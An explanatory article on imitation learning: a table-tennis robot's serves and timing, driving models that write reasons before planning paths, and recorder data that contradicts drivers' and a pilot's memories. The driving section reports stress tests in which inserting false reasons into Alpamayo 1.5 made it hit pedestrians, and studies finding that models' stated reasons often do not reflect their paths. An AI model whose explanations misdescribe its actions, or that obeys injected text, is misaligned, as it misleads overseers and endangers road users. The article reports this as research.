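| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches won by Ace |
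|---|---|---|
| Miyuu Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% |
| Tonin Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% |
| Fumiya Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% |
| Miu Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% |

All of them were playing Ace for the first time, and they might do better once they knew how it played. Hirano guessed that it could rank among the top ten women and around 50th among men. Between the 2025 matches and these, the team gave Ace stronger motors, a larger network, better physics models and slightly faster ball detection, so more practice was not the only reason it improved.

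### A human toss and a machine strike

The serve is the part of Ace's game that comes partly from human demonstration. In *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm*, Torrente, Maeda and colleagues (2026) recorded people tossing the ball with one arm and adapted their movements to the robot, which tosses from a small cup on the racket handle.

A program found the strike by trying many candidate serves in simulation. Each candidate consisted of up to ten numbers, which set the moment of contact, the racket's speed and angle, small adjustments to the contact point, and how quickly the arm returned to rest. The program penalised illegal serves according to what went wrong and scored legal ones for qualities such as spin, speed, placement and low flight. Finding one serve took about ten minutes on a desktop computer. Expert players then tried the serves on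 the real robot and helped pick those hard enough to use in matches.

A toss suits demonstration because it doesn't depend on an opponent, and the robot can repeat it to see where the ball goes. A whole serve is harder to copy. In an earlier project, Koç and Peters taught a robot to serve by moving its arm by hand. Torrente and colleagues say that this captured some of the style of a human serve, but that the quality of the demonstrations and the arm's limited wrist constrained the robot's serve.

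A weakness of Ace's method is that the robot plays each serve as a fixed sequence and does not react to the toss. Even with identical commands, the tossed ball's position varies by about a centimetre in each direction after 0.7 seconds. Of 100 serves taken straight from simulation, 54 worked on the real robot. Unusual tosses caused 16 of the 46 failures, and the rest came from errors in calibration or in the simulated physics. The team made the serves more reliable by testing each candidate serve against many recorded tosses instead of their average.

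From February 2026, Ace's serves had more spin than those of the professionals it faced. In March and April, about a fifth of Ace's serves won the point outright. Over all six rounds of matches since April 2025, Ace won somewhere between 51.5% and 58.7% of the points it served, allowing for chance. Professionals typically win about 53% of the points they serve.

### Anticipation for a slower body

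Sony AI puts the delay between a change in the ball's flight and Ace's response at 20.2 milliseconds, against about 230 for elite players. A ball moving at 20 metres a second travels 40 centimetres in the shorter time and 4.6 metres, well over the length of a table, in the longer one. The human figure is a reaction time, so it may exaggerate the gap for a stroke already under way. But people in Castiello's experiment took a tenth of a second to begin correcting a reach, which is still about five times as long as Ace's delay.

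If a fast shot arrives a quarter of a second after the opponent hits it, a human player who waits to see the ball leave the opponent's racket has about 20 milliseconds left to play the stroke, while Ace has about 230. Most shots allow more time. A study of top players cited by Mukai and colleagues found an average of 0.66 seconds between the opponent's hit and the player's own. Even then, the player's reaction takes up a third of the time.

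Good players therefore start early. *Analysis of Technical–Tactical Actions in High-Level Table Tennis Players* describes their play as automated and anticipatory, and *Opponent Hitting Behavior Prediction and Ball Location Control* treats it as common sense that they judge the spin from the opponent's stroke. The timing makes some anticipation unavoidable, although neither remark comes from an experiment on it.

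Suppose an engineer cloned a professional's movements for Ace. If the log recorded only the ball, the player would sometimes start moving before anything in the log explained why, because the real cue, perhaps the angle of the opponent's racket, would be missing. Filming the opponent would add the cue, but the clone would then learn to commit as early as the player did. The player has to guess because they would not have time to move if they waited. Ace can wait about 200 milliseconds longer and measure the spin before it moves.

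The engineer could shift the log to remove the player's delay, but the player chose where to stand and when to commit with that delay in mind. Even a much smaller mismatch hurt Ace's performance. Policies that Sony's team trained with sensor delays two or four times as long as the real ones returned fewer balls on average.

Ace still has to anticipate. Shots from professionals left it less time, so the team added a reward for moving early towards the place where it would hit the ball. Getting into position early is therefore worth teaching to both people and robots. But Ace can do it by predicting the ball's path from accurate measurements, much as a catcher can use the changing angle of gaze, without having to guess from the opponent's body where the shot will go.

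Ace may still have something to learn from human timing. It tends to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than people do, even when it would do better to move back from the table. Dürr says this habit "just emerged" in training and that the team does not particularly like it, because it may limit the variety of Ace's shots.

Another habit that nobody demonstrated helped Ace. Hirano noticed that it moved into place quickly, stopped and only then hit the ball, which made its shots hard to predict. She said the strongest human players do the same. Ace also showed none of the signs of nerves or discouragement that she looks for in people, so her anticipation was less useful against a robot.

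### Could cloning alone have worked?

These are reasons to expect difficulty with cloning, but neither team tested them properly. Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared LATENT only with methods that used reinforcement learning, and Sony's published comparisons for Ace don't include a clone of human players. The success of both robots shows that practice can work, but not that imitation would have failed with five years of development and a purpose-built robot.

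An older experiment, *GoalsEye* (Ding, Graesser and colleagues, 2022), comes closer to directly comparing demonstration with practice. The researchers trained a robot arm to hit table tennis balls to chosen spots. They labelled each demonstration with the spot where the ball landed, as if that had been the target. One policy learned only from these demonstrations. The other also practised, and every shot that made contact became a new example, labelled the same way, even if it missed its target. A shot aimed at the left corner that landed on the right became an example of how to hit to the right.

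| Balls landing within 30 cm of the target | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, widely varying balls | 9% | 21% |
| Real robot, similar balls each time | 56% | 61% |

Practice more than doubled the success rate on the harder task but made little difference on the easier one, where cloning alone beat amateurs from a robotics laboratory (33%). The comparison in simulation was uneven, because the policy that practised had 120,000 examples by the end and the other had only 3,600. Practice with the same method failed without demonstrations, because the robot hit the ball too rarely to learn from its attempts.

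However, the demonstrations came from another machine policy and already suited the robot's body, senses and delays, so this experiment is weak evidence about copying people. The same limitation applies to *SpikePingpong* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025). Its robot arm moved to the ball's predicted position, varied three of its joint angles at random and recorded the strokes that returned the ball. A network trained to imitate these strokes hit 92% of balls into 30-centimetre target zones and 70% into 20-centimetre zones.

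Speed alone therefore does not make cloning fail, at least for single returns. The harder problem is getting human demonstrations that a robot can use. Sony has some of the data for a fairer test, since its cameras track players' bodies and rackets as well as the ball, and its team has recorded 1,243 serves by professionals. A clone could learn what racket position, angle and speed a professional would choose for each incoming ball, and a separate planner could work out the arm's movements. The racket measurements would probably be the least reliable part of the data. Sony's team found it hard to measure the speed of players' unmarked rackets accurately, and an error of a fraction of a degree in the angle can spoil a shot.

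## Driving models trained on written reasons

Drivers often have time to reason in words, unlike table tennis players in a rally. A driver waiting at a junction may have several seconds to think, and a reason that fits in a sentence. Companies and laboratories therefore train some driving models on both the path a human driver took and a written reason for taking it. The trained model, which researchers call a vision-language-action model, takes in camera images, writes its own reason and plans a path for the next few seconds.

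The driver seldom supplies the reasons used in training. Other people or models add them later from the recording. Training on these reasons may still make the model drive better, but they may not explain what the driver did or what the model does.

### Who writes the reasons

The practice goes back to a dataset called BDD-X, which Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues described in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018). They hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to explain 77 hours of dashcam video of ordinary driving. They chose annotators who knew US driving rules and asked them to imagine being a driving instructor. Each annotator typed what the car did into one box and why into another, according to *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023). The dataset has about 26,000 annotations, which average 13.8 words for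 the action and reason combined, as *X-Blocks* (2026) reports.

These annotators had only a dashcam's view. They could not feel the car, see where the driver was looking or know where the driver was going. Asking the drivers afterwards might not have helped much, because the reasons people give for their own actions often match what an outsider would guess.

A smaller dataset, SAX, has 9.5 hours of driving in London with commentary the drivers spoke as they drove. This is closer to the thinking aloud that Ericsson and Simon trusted, though commentary can also include explanations. The written explanations in SAX use only 34 different words, compared with 1,668 in BDD-X, so they can't distinguish many reasons.

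The review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes the original BDD-X system, in which one model drove while a second produced the explanations. Newer models generate the reason before the path, so the reason could in principle affect the driving.

### From logged motion to a reason

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, one of the best-known models of this kind, writes a single sentence, called a Chain of Causation, and plans a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. The sentence links a decision about speed or steering to its supposed cause in the scene, typically in a form like "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." The contributor list of *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) credits some people with leading human annotation and others with an automatic labelling system, so the training reasons come from both people and machines. It also credits one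 person with a language-model program for evaluating the sentences.

The Chinese carmaker XPeng gives a fuller account of automatic labelling. XPeng's Foundation Model Team (2026), in *XCoT-VLA*, describes these steps:

1. **Name the action.** A program examines the car's motion from three seconds before a given moment to six seconds after it. From the speed, acceleration and position in the lane, it works out what the car did, such as slowing to a stop.
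2. **Ask for causes.** Several vision-language models receive the scene and the action, and each writes an explanation.
3. **Take the consensus.** Another program sorts the explanations into categories, such as traffic rules or other road users, and keeps the reason on which the models agree most.
4. **Shorten it.** The action and the reason become two to six standard labels. A right turn near a pedestrian might become "prepare to turn right", "decelerate" and "yield to a hazard".

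A Chain of Causation stays in sentence form, while XPeng uses labels because the car has to produce them in real time.

The action in such a label is more trustworthy than the cause. The action comes from the log, so it is about as reliable as the sensors. The cause is a guess by models that are given the driver's next action and only what the car recorded. If the driver braked at a horn and the log has no sound, the models will have to attribute the braking to something visible. Several models can also agree on a wrong cause, just as most of the ball players that Reed and colleagues questioned agreed on a wrong answer about the highest point of the flight.

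Models also tend to find too many causes. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, a leading language model, mark what was affecting the car in 3,189 driving scenes. Human reviewers corrected 46% of the results. Nine-tenths of the corrections changed an object's causal role, most often from cause to irrelevant. The reviewers were outsiders too, but they were at least checking for this mistake.

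### Good answers and good paths

CausalDriveBench tests whether driving models understand what matters in a scene. Chembu and colleagues built it from 850 real scenes in Boston and Singapore, and sorted the visible objects by whether removing them would change what the car did. At a junction, a green light is a cause of the car going ahead. A pedestrian at the kerb could become a cause by stepping out, and a parked car may be irrelevant. One of the 7,285 questions might ask whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red.

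The researchers tested ten driving models and three general-purpose ones. Four of the 13 scored below 45.8%, the score expected from guessing. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, scored highest at 70.6%, and the best driving model, ImpromptuVLA, scored 69.3%. Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to R1, scored 36.9%, although NVIDIA built it on Cosmos-Reason-2. Some of that drop may be due to answer format, because the scoring program marked any answer it could not parse as wrong, and Alpamayo was trained to plan paths, not to answer yes-or-no questions.

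Models that answered questions well did not necessarily drive well. Across the 13 models, the correlation between question score and error in the planned path was −0.1. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so this is weak evidence that the two abilities are unrelated. A correlation across models also can't show whether the reason a model writes affects the path it plans.

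Chembu and colleagues also asked the models to plan for altered scenes. UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths for the recorded scenes, with an average error of 0.68 metres. When a question changed the scene in a way that should have changed the car's behaviour, its average error was 2.90 metres. The gap is large, although programs and language models supplied the correct paths for these altered scenes, since no human had driven them.

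In their most direct test, the researchers replaced the models' reasons with others that called for incompatible actions. Alpamayo 1.5 planned the same path every time. So did another model, OpenREAD, as long as it had camera images. But the test covered only four models on a single scene, so it proves only that a model's stated reason can have no effect on its plan.

### Changing the reason and nothing else

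The way these models work makes it easy for them to ignore the reason. Let o be what the model observes, z the reason it writes and a the path it plans. The probability of a particular reason and path together is

π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

The path depends on the reason but also directly on the observation. If the images are enough to predict what the driver did, the trained model may make little or no use of the reason. A researcher can test this by keeping the observation the same, replacing the reason and checking whether the path changes. Nisbett and Wilson used a similar test when they removed the crib passage from the story and measured how moving people found it.

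Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models this way. A network's output can shift slightly with any change of wording, so they compared each edit with a harmless paraphrase of the same reason:

effect = (shift caused by the edit) − (shift caused by the paraphrase)

The shift is the average distance between the new path and the original. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

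| Effect on the path, in metres | Reason deleted | Replaced with meaningless filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

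AutoVLA and ORION depended more on having ordinary text than on what it meant. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning, but even the strongest edit to the text moved its path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's written reason changed its planned path barely more than paraphrasing the reason did. The model can apparently plan nearly the same path from the cameras and the car's recent motion alone, though a false reason can still change the path.

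In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that false reasons could have much larger effects. They put Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty street in a driving simulator and kept inserting a reason to brake for a car that was not there. After 5.9 seconds, it had travelled 20 metres less than it did with its own reasons. To check that inserting text was not itself the cause, they also reinserted the model's own words, and its planned path did not change at all.

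They then placed real obstacles in the simulated road and inserted the message that the road was clear. The model hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the centre in three of four. It had stopped every time when using its own reasons. The message had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane, so the text seems to matter most when the obstacle is hard to see.

These studies found very different effects on Alpamayo 1.5, ranging from none to a crash. Chembu and colleagues tested only one scene. Nguyen and colleagues used a simulator that looks unlike the real video Alpamayo was trained on, which probably made the images less useful to the model and the text more influential. They describe their effect sizes as upper limits. Manalu and colleagues used 349 real driving events from an NVIDIA dataset, so the moderate effect they found is probably the best guide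 to ordinary use.

Further training may have strengthened the link between reasons and actions. Alpamayo 1.5 had a stage of reinforcement learning intended to make the two agree. The public version of R1 lacked this stage, and Nguyen and colleagues found that its responses were three to five times weaker. A stronger link makes the stated reason a better guide to the action, but it also makes a mistaken reason more likely to cause an accident.

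ORION did respond to inserted text in the simulator, but not because of what the text meant. Inserting one of its own descriptions made it plan to drive more slowly. When Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the description's words into nonsense, the effect was almost identical. Repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect.

### When the reason and the path change together

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) report a result that seems to show a strong link between Alpamayo-R1's stated reasons and its driving paths. They ran the model on 1,996 driving scenes, then added noise, fog, darkness or glare to the images in eight ways. The stated reason changed by at least one word in about a third of the 15,968 altered cases. In those cases, the path moved by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same.

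The measure combines the differences at all 64 points of the path into one number, so the distances are larger than the gap at any single point. If the difference were equal at every point, 21.8 metres would mean about 2.7 metres at each. Converting the distances this way doesn't change the ratio of 5.3.

The larger problem is that Priyadershi and Frtunikj altered the images, which affect both the reason and the path. A car could have two programs that share a camera but never communicate, one that brakes for pedestrians and one that writes captions. If fog hid the pedestrian in 30 of 100 scenes, the caption would change to "the road is clear" and the car would fail to brake in those 30, while nothing would change in the other 70. The path would change exactly when the caption did, which is a stronger pattern than the one in Alpamayo-R1. But editing the captions by hand would not change how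 the car drives.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj accept that their result is a correlation and that the reason and the path may both draw on the same internal information. The edits by Manalu and colleagues are the better test of whether the reason affects the path. For R1, one of the three edits that changed the meaning had a sizeable effect and the other two had little.

A changed reason could still be a useful warning. With mild noise, the reason changed in 79% of the cases where the path changed greatly and in 4% of the other cases, which would be false alarms. With heavy noise, those figures were 63% and 27%. But a real car in fog would have no clear image for comparison, so an engineer would need another way to tell that the reason had changed.

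Checking whether a model's actions match its stated reasons has the same limitation. In the simulator, ORION's stated intentions agreed with its actions most of the time, even though it responded as readily to nonsense as to anything sensible. They agreed because the intentions and the actions were both responses to the same images.

Disagreement is more informative, if the researcher measures it properly. Manalu and colleagues found that when Alpamayo 1.5 generated text saying it would move left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes. But Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) point out in *Drive the Thoughts* that a car following a bend can appear to be changing lanes if the measurement doesn't account for the road's shape. Bends may therefore explain some of these mismatches.

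Yu and colleagues examined 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's outputs by hand. They rejected a third of the reasons, mostly for claims the images did not support, such as that a car was ahead when it was in the next lane. The other 100 reasons were sound, but the planned path did not match 26 of them. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. They chose the scenes to cover many kinds of driving, so these are not the rates to expect on an average trip. Still, a mismatch seems to be a useful warning sign of an unsafe path, whatever its cause.

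### How an unfaithful reason can help

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish whether a model's written reasons are **functional**, meaning that writing them improves the driving, from whether they are **faithful**, meaning that they reflect how the model chose its action. They compared Alpamayo on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning, and found that the later version often planned better paths even where its reasons had not improved or had become worse.

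They then trained their own driving model with an extra reward for consistency. A separate network checked whether the description fitted the scene, whether the justification followed from it, and whether the decision and path matched. The model passed every check on 61% of its outputs, compared with 43% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths, but its average path error was about 4% higher.

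Foutter and colleagues also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to images of 66 scenes. Their model gave both a suitable reason and a matching path in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. These are too few scenes to show that faithful reasons help in emergencies. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass every consistency check and still choose its path by a process other than its written reasoning.

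The evidence that written reasons can improve driving is better. Priyadershi and Frtunikj cite NVIDIA's report that Alpamayo-R1 improved planning by 12% in difficult situations. XPeng's team reports that its labels reduced the average error along the road by 20% and the final sideways error in lane changes by 60%.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also stopped R1 from writing its reasons. Its average path error was 2.33 metres without them and 2.06 with them, a difference of 11.8%, and the reasons helped most in lane changes. But R1 had learned to write before it planned, so removing the text may have hurt it only because the situation was unfamiliar. The table above gives some support for this, since deleting R1's reason moved its path by 0.22 metres, while replacing it with filler of the same length moved it by only 0.03. These figures measure how far the path moved, not whether it got worse, but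 they suggest that having some text there may matter more than having a reason.

Written reasons can also help during training without influencing the model much later. To predict the words "stopped truck", a network has to pick out the truck in the image, and the part that plans the path can use the same information. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by NVIDIA researchers, suggests that written reasoning may be most useful as a "training-time scaffold". It cites OneVL, a model that replaces the text with six internal codes. OneVL scored 88.84 on a planning test and took 4.46 seconds, while a version that wrote out its reasoning scored 88.29 and took 6.58 seconds.

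A label can also help by naming the manoeuvre. If the model first commits to "nudge left", it only has to plan a path to the left, so it is less likely to average two routes, as the clone that hit the tree did. This works even if nobody recorded why the driver went left, because the label still names the correct action. This may explain much of the benefit of XPeng's labels, which take the action from the log.

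Training on written reasons doesn't guarantee better driving. According to Manalu and colleagues, Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without written reasoning and found that planning could remain strong without it. Writing out reasons also takes time. On the research computer that Priyadershi and Frtunikj used, Alpamayo-R1 needed 8 to 15 seconds to plan a path covering 6.4 seconds. XPeng's short labels can be produced fast enough for a moving car, but they have room for little more than the manoeuvre and a broad category of cause.

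### Taking the reasons from a planner

In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoided guessing at a driver's reasons by training a model to copy planning programs, which follow written rules, instead of a human driver. One of these programs proposes several paths, rejects those that fail its safety checks, scores the rest and chooses the best. They recorded these steps as the program ran and turned them into text describing the scene, the rule that applied, the options considered and the decision. The recorded reason therefore comes from the same calculation that chose the path.

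The researchers used three planners, picking the most reliable one for each type of situation, and made 77,558 training examples from 520 simulated scenarios. With three cameras, adding detailed reasons cut the average path error over three seconds by 45% and the share of paths that missed badly from 8.3% to 6.4%. Short reasons, which gave the decision without the full process of elimination, produced most of the improvement in average error. All the models were trained to copy the same paths, so the gain came from the text.

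The training reasons reflect how the planner chose its path, but the trained model's reasons may not reflect how it chooses its own. Although the model produces a reason before a path, it can still plan mainly from the images. Gao and colleagues did not report editing the trained model's reasons to see whether its path changed. The experiment also took place entirely in simulation and treated the planner's path as the correct answer, so a low error means only that the model copied the planner closely.

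The method also loses what made demonstrations attractive, because a planner contains only the rules its programmers could write, as the old expert systems did. One of the three planners was designed for following cars and changing lanes, and had limited ability at junctions and turns. A model that learned only from this planner missed badly on 30% of its paths. Choosing among several planners fills some of the gaps, but only where one of them has a suitable rule.

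An experienced driver might ease off the accelerator because a pedestrian on the pavement looks about to step out, without being able to say what cue they noticed. A log of that drive contains the early slowing, and a camera may have caught the cue. Even if an annotator explained the slowing wrongly, a model could still learn from the images to link the cue with slowing down. A planner with no rule for that cue would have kept the same speed, and its recorded reason would have accurately described how it made that decision.

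## Records from cars and aircraft in service

Many cars and all airliners carry recorders for accident investigators. Researchers can use the data to compare what people remember doing in a real emergency with what their hands and feet did. The laboratory experiments could only approximate this comparison.

### Drivers who were sure they had braked

Since at least the 1970s, some drivers have reported that their car surged forward as they pressed the brake. The US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes its first investigation of such reports in *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2015). The investigation, EA78-110, covered about 60 million General Motors cars and closed in 1986 after eight years. NHTSA concluded that many of the drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake, and that many of them still believed they had pressed the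 brake.

More recent investigators have had recordings of the pedals. In case DP14-003, the owner of a Toyota Corolla asked for an investigation after his wife hit a parked car. NHTSA obtained recorder data for her crash and 16 others. Each recorder had stored the car's speed, the accelerator's position and whether the driver was touching the brake, about once a second for the last five seconds before the crash. Fifteen of the 17 drivers said that the car accelerated after they braked. Their recordings fall into the following groups.

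| Furthest the accelerator went | No braking recorded | Braking recorded only at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Top third of its range | 8 | 1 |
| Middle third | 2 | 1 |
| Bottom third, or no movement | 1 | 2 |

None of the 15 recordings shows any braking before the crash, and 12 show a moderate or hard press of the accelerator. The other three are less clear, and one of them shows neither pedal moving.

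NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021), for case DP20-001, reviewed recorded data from a larger set of crashes, 118 involving Teslas. Among the crashes with complaints of sudden acceleration, the accelerator was at least 85% of the way down in 97%. The driver did not brake in 90%, and in the rest braking began less than a second before impact.

One of these drivers said she had stopped in her driveway and was waiting for the garage door to open fully when the car shot forward into a stone wall. The car's front camera showed that it never stopped and that the garage doors stayed shut. According to the log, she was turning in at about 5 miles an hour when the accelerator began to move, two seconds before impact. It reached 88% in about a second and was back at zero 0.9 seconds before impact. The brake came on half a second later, too late to prevent the crash.

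Her foot had therefore moved from the wrong pedal to the right one in little more than a second and a half, yet she reported no mistake and may never have noticed it. People in Castiello's experiment also began correcting a reach well before they reported that anything had changed.

NHTSA found a similar pattern in three Toyota parking crashes in case DP15-005. In case DP23-001, a petitioner argued that Tesla's controls make pedal errors more likely, partly because drivers can slow the car just by lifting off the accelerator. NHTSA denied that petition too. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the agency cited data showing that the cars had responded as intended, as well as the very small number of relevant incidents. Such data can rule out a defect in the car, but they don't explain why the driver pressed the wrong pedal.

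### What the foot did and what the driver meant

*Cars gone wild* (Schmidt and Young, 2010) summarises an explanation that the psychologist Richard Schmidt proposed in 1989. The driver decides to press the brake, but aimed movements vary a little each time, and occasionally the foot lands on the accelerator. When the car speeds up, the driver presses harder, believing the pedal is the brake. On this account, a driver who says "I pressed the brake" is describing the movement they intended rather than the one they made.

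A recorder can't show whether a driver is sincere. Someone who blames the car may hope to avoid responsibility or win compensation. But Schmidt's explanation doesn't require anyone to lie, and people in the laboratory misreported their movements when they had nothing to gain.

Schmidt and Young searched more than a million police reports from North Carolina and found 3,740 crashes that clearly involved a pedal error. In 84% of them the driver was neither hurried nor distracted, so haste is a poor explanation for most. Turning may matter more. When the car was turning, 58% of the errors were direct hits on the wrong pedal rather than slips off the brake, compared with 10% when it was stationary. Many of the Tesla drivers had also turned the steering wheel far to one side when they crashed, but that is only suggestive because people turn the wheel a lot when they park anyway.

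Schmidt and Young overstate the case when they suggest that pedal errors might account for every recent report of unintended acceleration. NHTSA attributes a fatal Toyota crash in August 2009 to a floor mat that trapped the accelerator. Among the Corolla complaints, it also found two crashes in which a mat had slid over the accelerator and under the brake, so when the drivers pressed the brake, the mat pressed the accelerator too.

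### Gaps and errors in the recordings

The crash that prompted the Corolla petition is one of the three unclear ones. At impact, the recorder showed the brake on and the accelerator at rest, but the engine speed had doubled in less than two seconds. The petitioner took this as proof that his wife was right.

NHTSA answered that the readings were not all from the same instant. The brake signal updated immediately, but the speed and accelerator signals updated only about every half-second, and the recorder sampled them even more slowly. The agency's engineers confirmed in tests that a quick press of the accelerator could fall between two samples. They also found that less than 20 pounds of force on the brake pedal would hold the car still at full throttle.

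Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy that had followed the case, objected in *NHTSA Denies Toyota Unintended Acceleration Defect Petition* that the readout matched the driver's account quite well, and that recorder data had become "a Rorschach" in which the agency always saw driver error. The objection has some merit for this crash, since NHTSA was relying on an accelerator press that the recorder had missed. The brake tests are better evidence, as are the 12 other crashes in which the recorder did register the accelerator being pressed.

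It would be hard to clone a driver from this recorder's data because the movement that matters can happen between two readings, as it can when a cyclist's handlebars are logged once a second.

Recordings can also be wrong. Some reports from the Tesla Model 3's recorder reversed the sign of the acceleration, so that a car gaining speed appeared to be slowing down. An outside analyst used these figures to argue that a faulty brake-light switch made the brake pedal act as an accelerator. NHTSA rejected the theory because the speed, the pedal position and the video all contradicted it. Investigators might not have found the error if they had had data from only one instrument.

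### The ditching of flight 1549

On January 15, 2009, geese disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549 soon after take-off from New York. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. Before he had seen the data, he gave an interview to Air & Space magazine in which he declined to guess how fast the aircraft had been going when the engines failed. He said he had pushed the nose down to reach and hold the speed that gives the most lift for the least drag.

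He told accident investigators much the same. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), compares his account with the flight recorder data. He thought he had held the recommended gliding speed until he extended the flaps, and had then stayed safely above the lowest speed that leaves a proper margin before a stall. In fact, the aircraft was below the recommended gliding speed for most of the descent. In the minute before the flaps moved, it flew at about 185 to 193 knots, when the recommended speed was about 223. Over the last 200 feet, it was also 15 to 19 knots below that minimum for avoiding a stall with a proper margin.

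The captain's account gives the speeds he was aiming for. The NTSB attributes the difference between those and the lower speeds he flew to stress and a heavy workload, which narrowed his attention to the flight path. The aircraft has a spoken low-speed warning, but alarms about the approaching ground take priority over it, and 15 of those sounded in the last 300 feet of the descent. The low speed made it harder to level off before touchdown. The aircraft hit the water while sinking at 12.5 feet per second, compared with the 3.5 its designers had assumed.

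This doesn't make it a poor landing. The NTSB had pilots attempt the same ditching in a simulator, knowing what was coming and aiming to descend at half a degree. In 11 of 12 usable runs they descended at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees, and the captain's angle of 3.4 degrees was within that range. Knowing the target angle did not enable the pilots to achieve it, as Ryle would have expected.

The recorder shows that about two seconds before touchdown, the captain pulled the sidestick all the way back to raise the nose and held it there. A simulation by Airbus showed that the flight computers weakened this command, because they limit how far the nose can rise at low speed to prevent a stall. Airbus did not teach pilots about this effect.

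The stick position therefore records only part of the action. A clone trained on it might learn to pull the stick fully back near the water, which could stall an aircraft without the same protection.

The demonstration was better than the written procedure in one respect. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, straight after the bird strike. The checklist put this step eleventh, and the crew ran out of time before reaching it. Starting the unit early kept the flight computers fully working, and therefore the stall protection too. An engineer who copied the flight instead of the checklist would have got the better order, but also the low airspeed.

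### Comparisons that nobody makes

Investigators usually compare memories with recordings only after something has gone wrong. If a pilot misremembers the airspeed on a routine flight, or a driver briefly touches the wrong pedal in an empty car park, there is usually no interview to check against the recording.

The pedal cases are even more selective, because they began with people who blamed the car. From 2004 to 2008, police in North Carolina recorded 2,411 crashes in which drivers acknowledged a pedal error. Over the same period, NHTSA received fewer than 40 complaints of sudden acceleration crashes from that state. Publicity also affects the number of complaints. Speed-control complaints about the Corolla rose by 12,800% in the year Toyota's recalls were in the news.

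These records show that a person can give a detailed and confident account of a recent emergency and still be wrong about the movement that caused it. They can't show how often drivers misremember which pedal they pressed, and they don't support the conclusion that most people who press the wrong one never find out.

### Timing a response without asking about it

The NTSB's simulator tests also show how much a judgment of human performance can depend on timing. Pilots who turned back towards an airport immediately after the bird strike landed safely in 8 of 15 usable runs. The tests included only one attempt with a 35-second delay, to allow for the time a real crew needs to understand what has happened, and it failed.

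Engineers who test driverless cars need similar allowances, measured in tenths of a second, to decide whether a good human driver would have avoided a crash. Asking drivers how fast they react would be useless, and measuring their reaction times is difficult because traffic rarely provides a clear moment to start the clock. When a car waiting in a side road begins to creep forward, for example, the emergency could start when its wheels first turn or only when it crosses the line.

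*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes an answer that Engström and colleagues at Waymo, the driverless-car company, gave in 2022. They start the clock at the first evidence that contradicts what a driver would have expected. The driver then gathers more evidence until it is enough to justify acting. In the simplest version, the response time is

R = a + b × (t₂ − t₁)

where t₁ is when the surprising event starts, t₂ is when it has fully unfolded, and a and b are numbers fitted to human drivers in recorded conflicts. Suppose, with invented values, that a is 0.4 seconds and b is 0.7. If a pedestrian steps into the road in half a second, the predicted response takes 0.75 seconds. If a car ahead slows gradually over two seconds, it takes 1.8. A single average reaction time would be wrong for both.

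Waymo uses this model to define an imaginary driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict, and compares its own cars with that driver in staged emergencies. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) gives a larger value of *a* for conflicts with vehicles than for conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. The imaginary driver therefore responds sooner to vulnerable road users, which makes those tests harder for the car to pass.

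Engineers use similar models to estimate whether a driverless car would have crashed if its test driver had not taken over, which depends partly on what nearby drivers would have done. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that Waymo simulates these drivers' braking and swerving with models calibrated on recorded collisions and near-collisions. Each model gives one fixed response to a given situation, so it leaves out the variation between real drivers.

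UN Regulation 157, which sets international rules for cars that steer themselves within a motorway lane, has a simpler model of a competent and careful driver. When another car cuts in, timing starts once that car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and then 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 times gravity. At 60 kilometres an hour, this driver travels about 19 metres before the brakes begin to act and about 42 metres in total before stopping.

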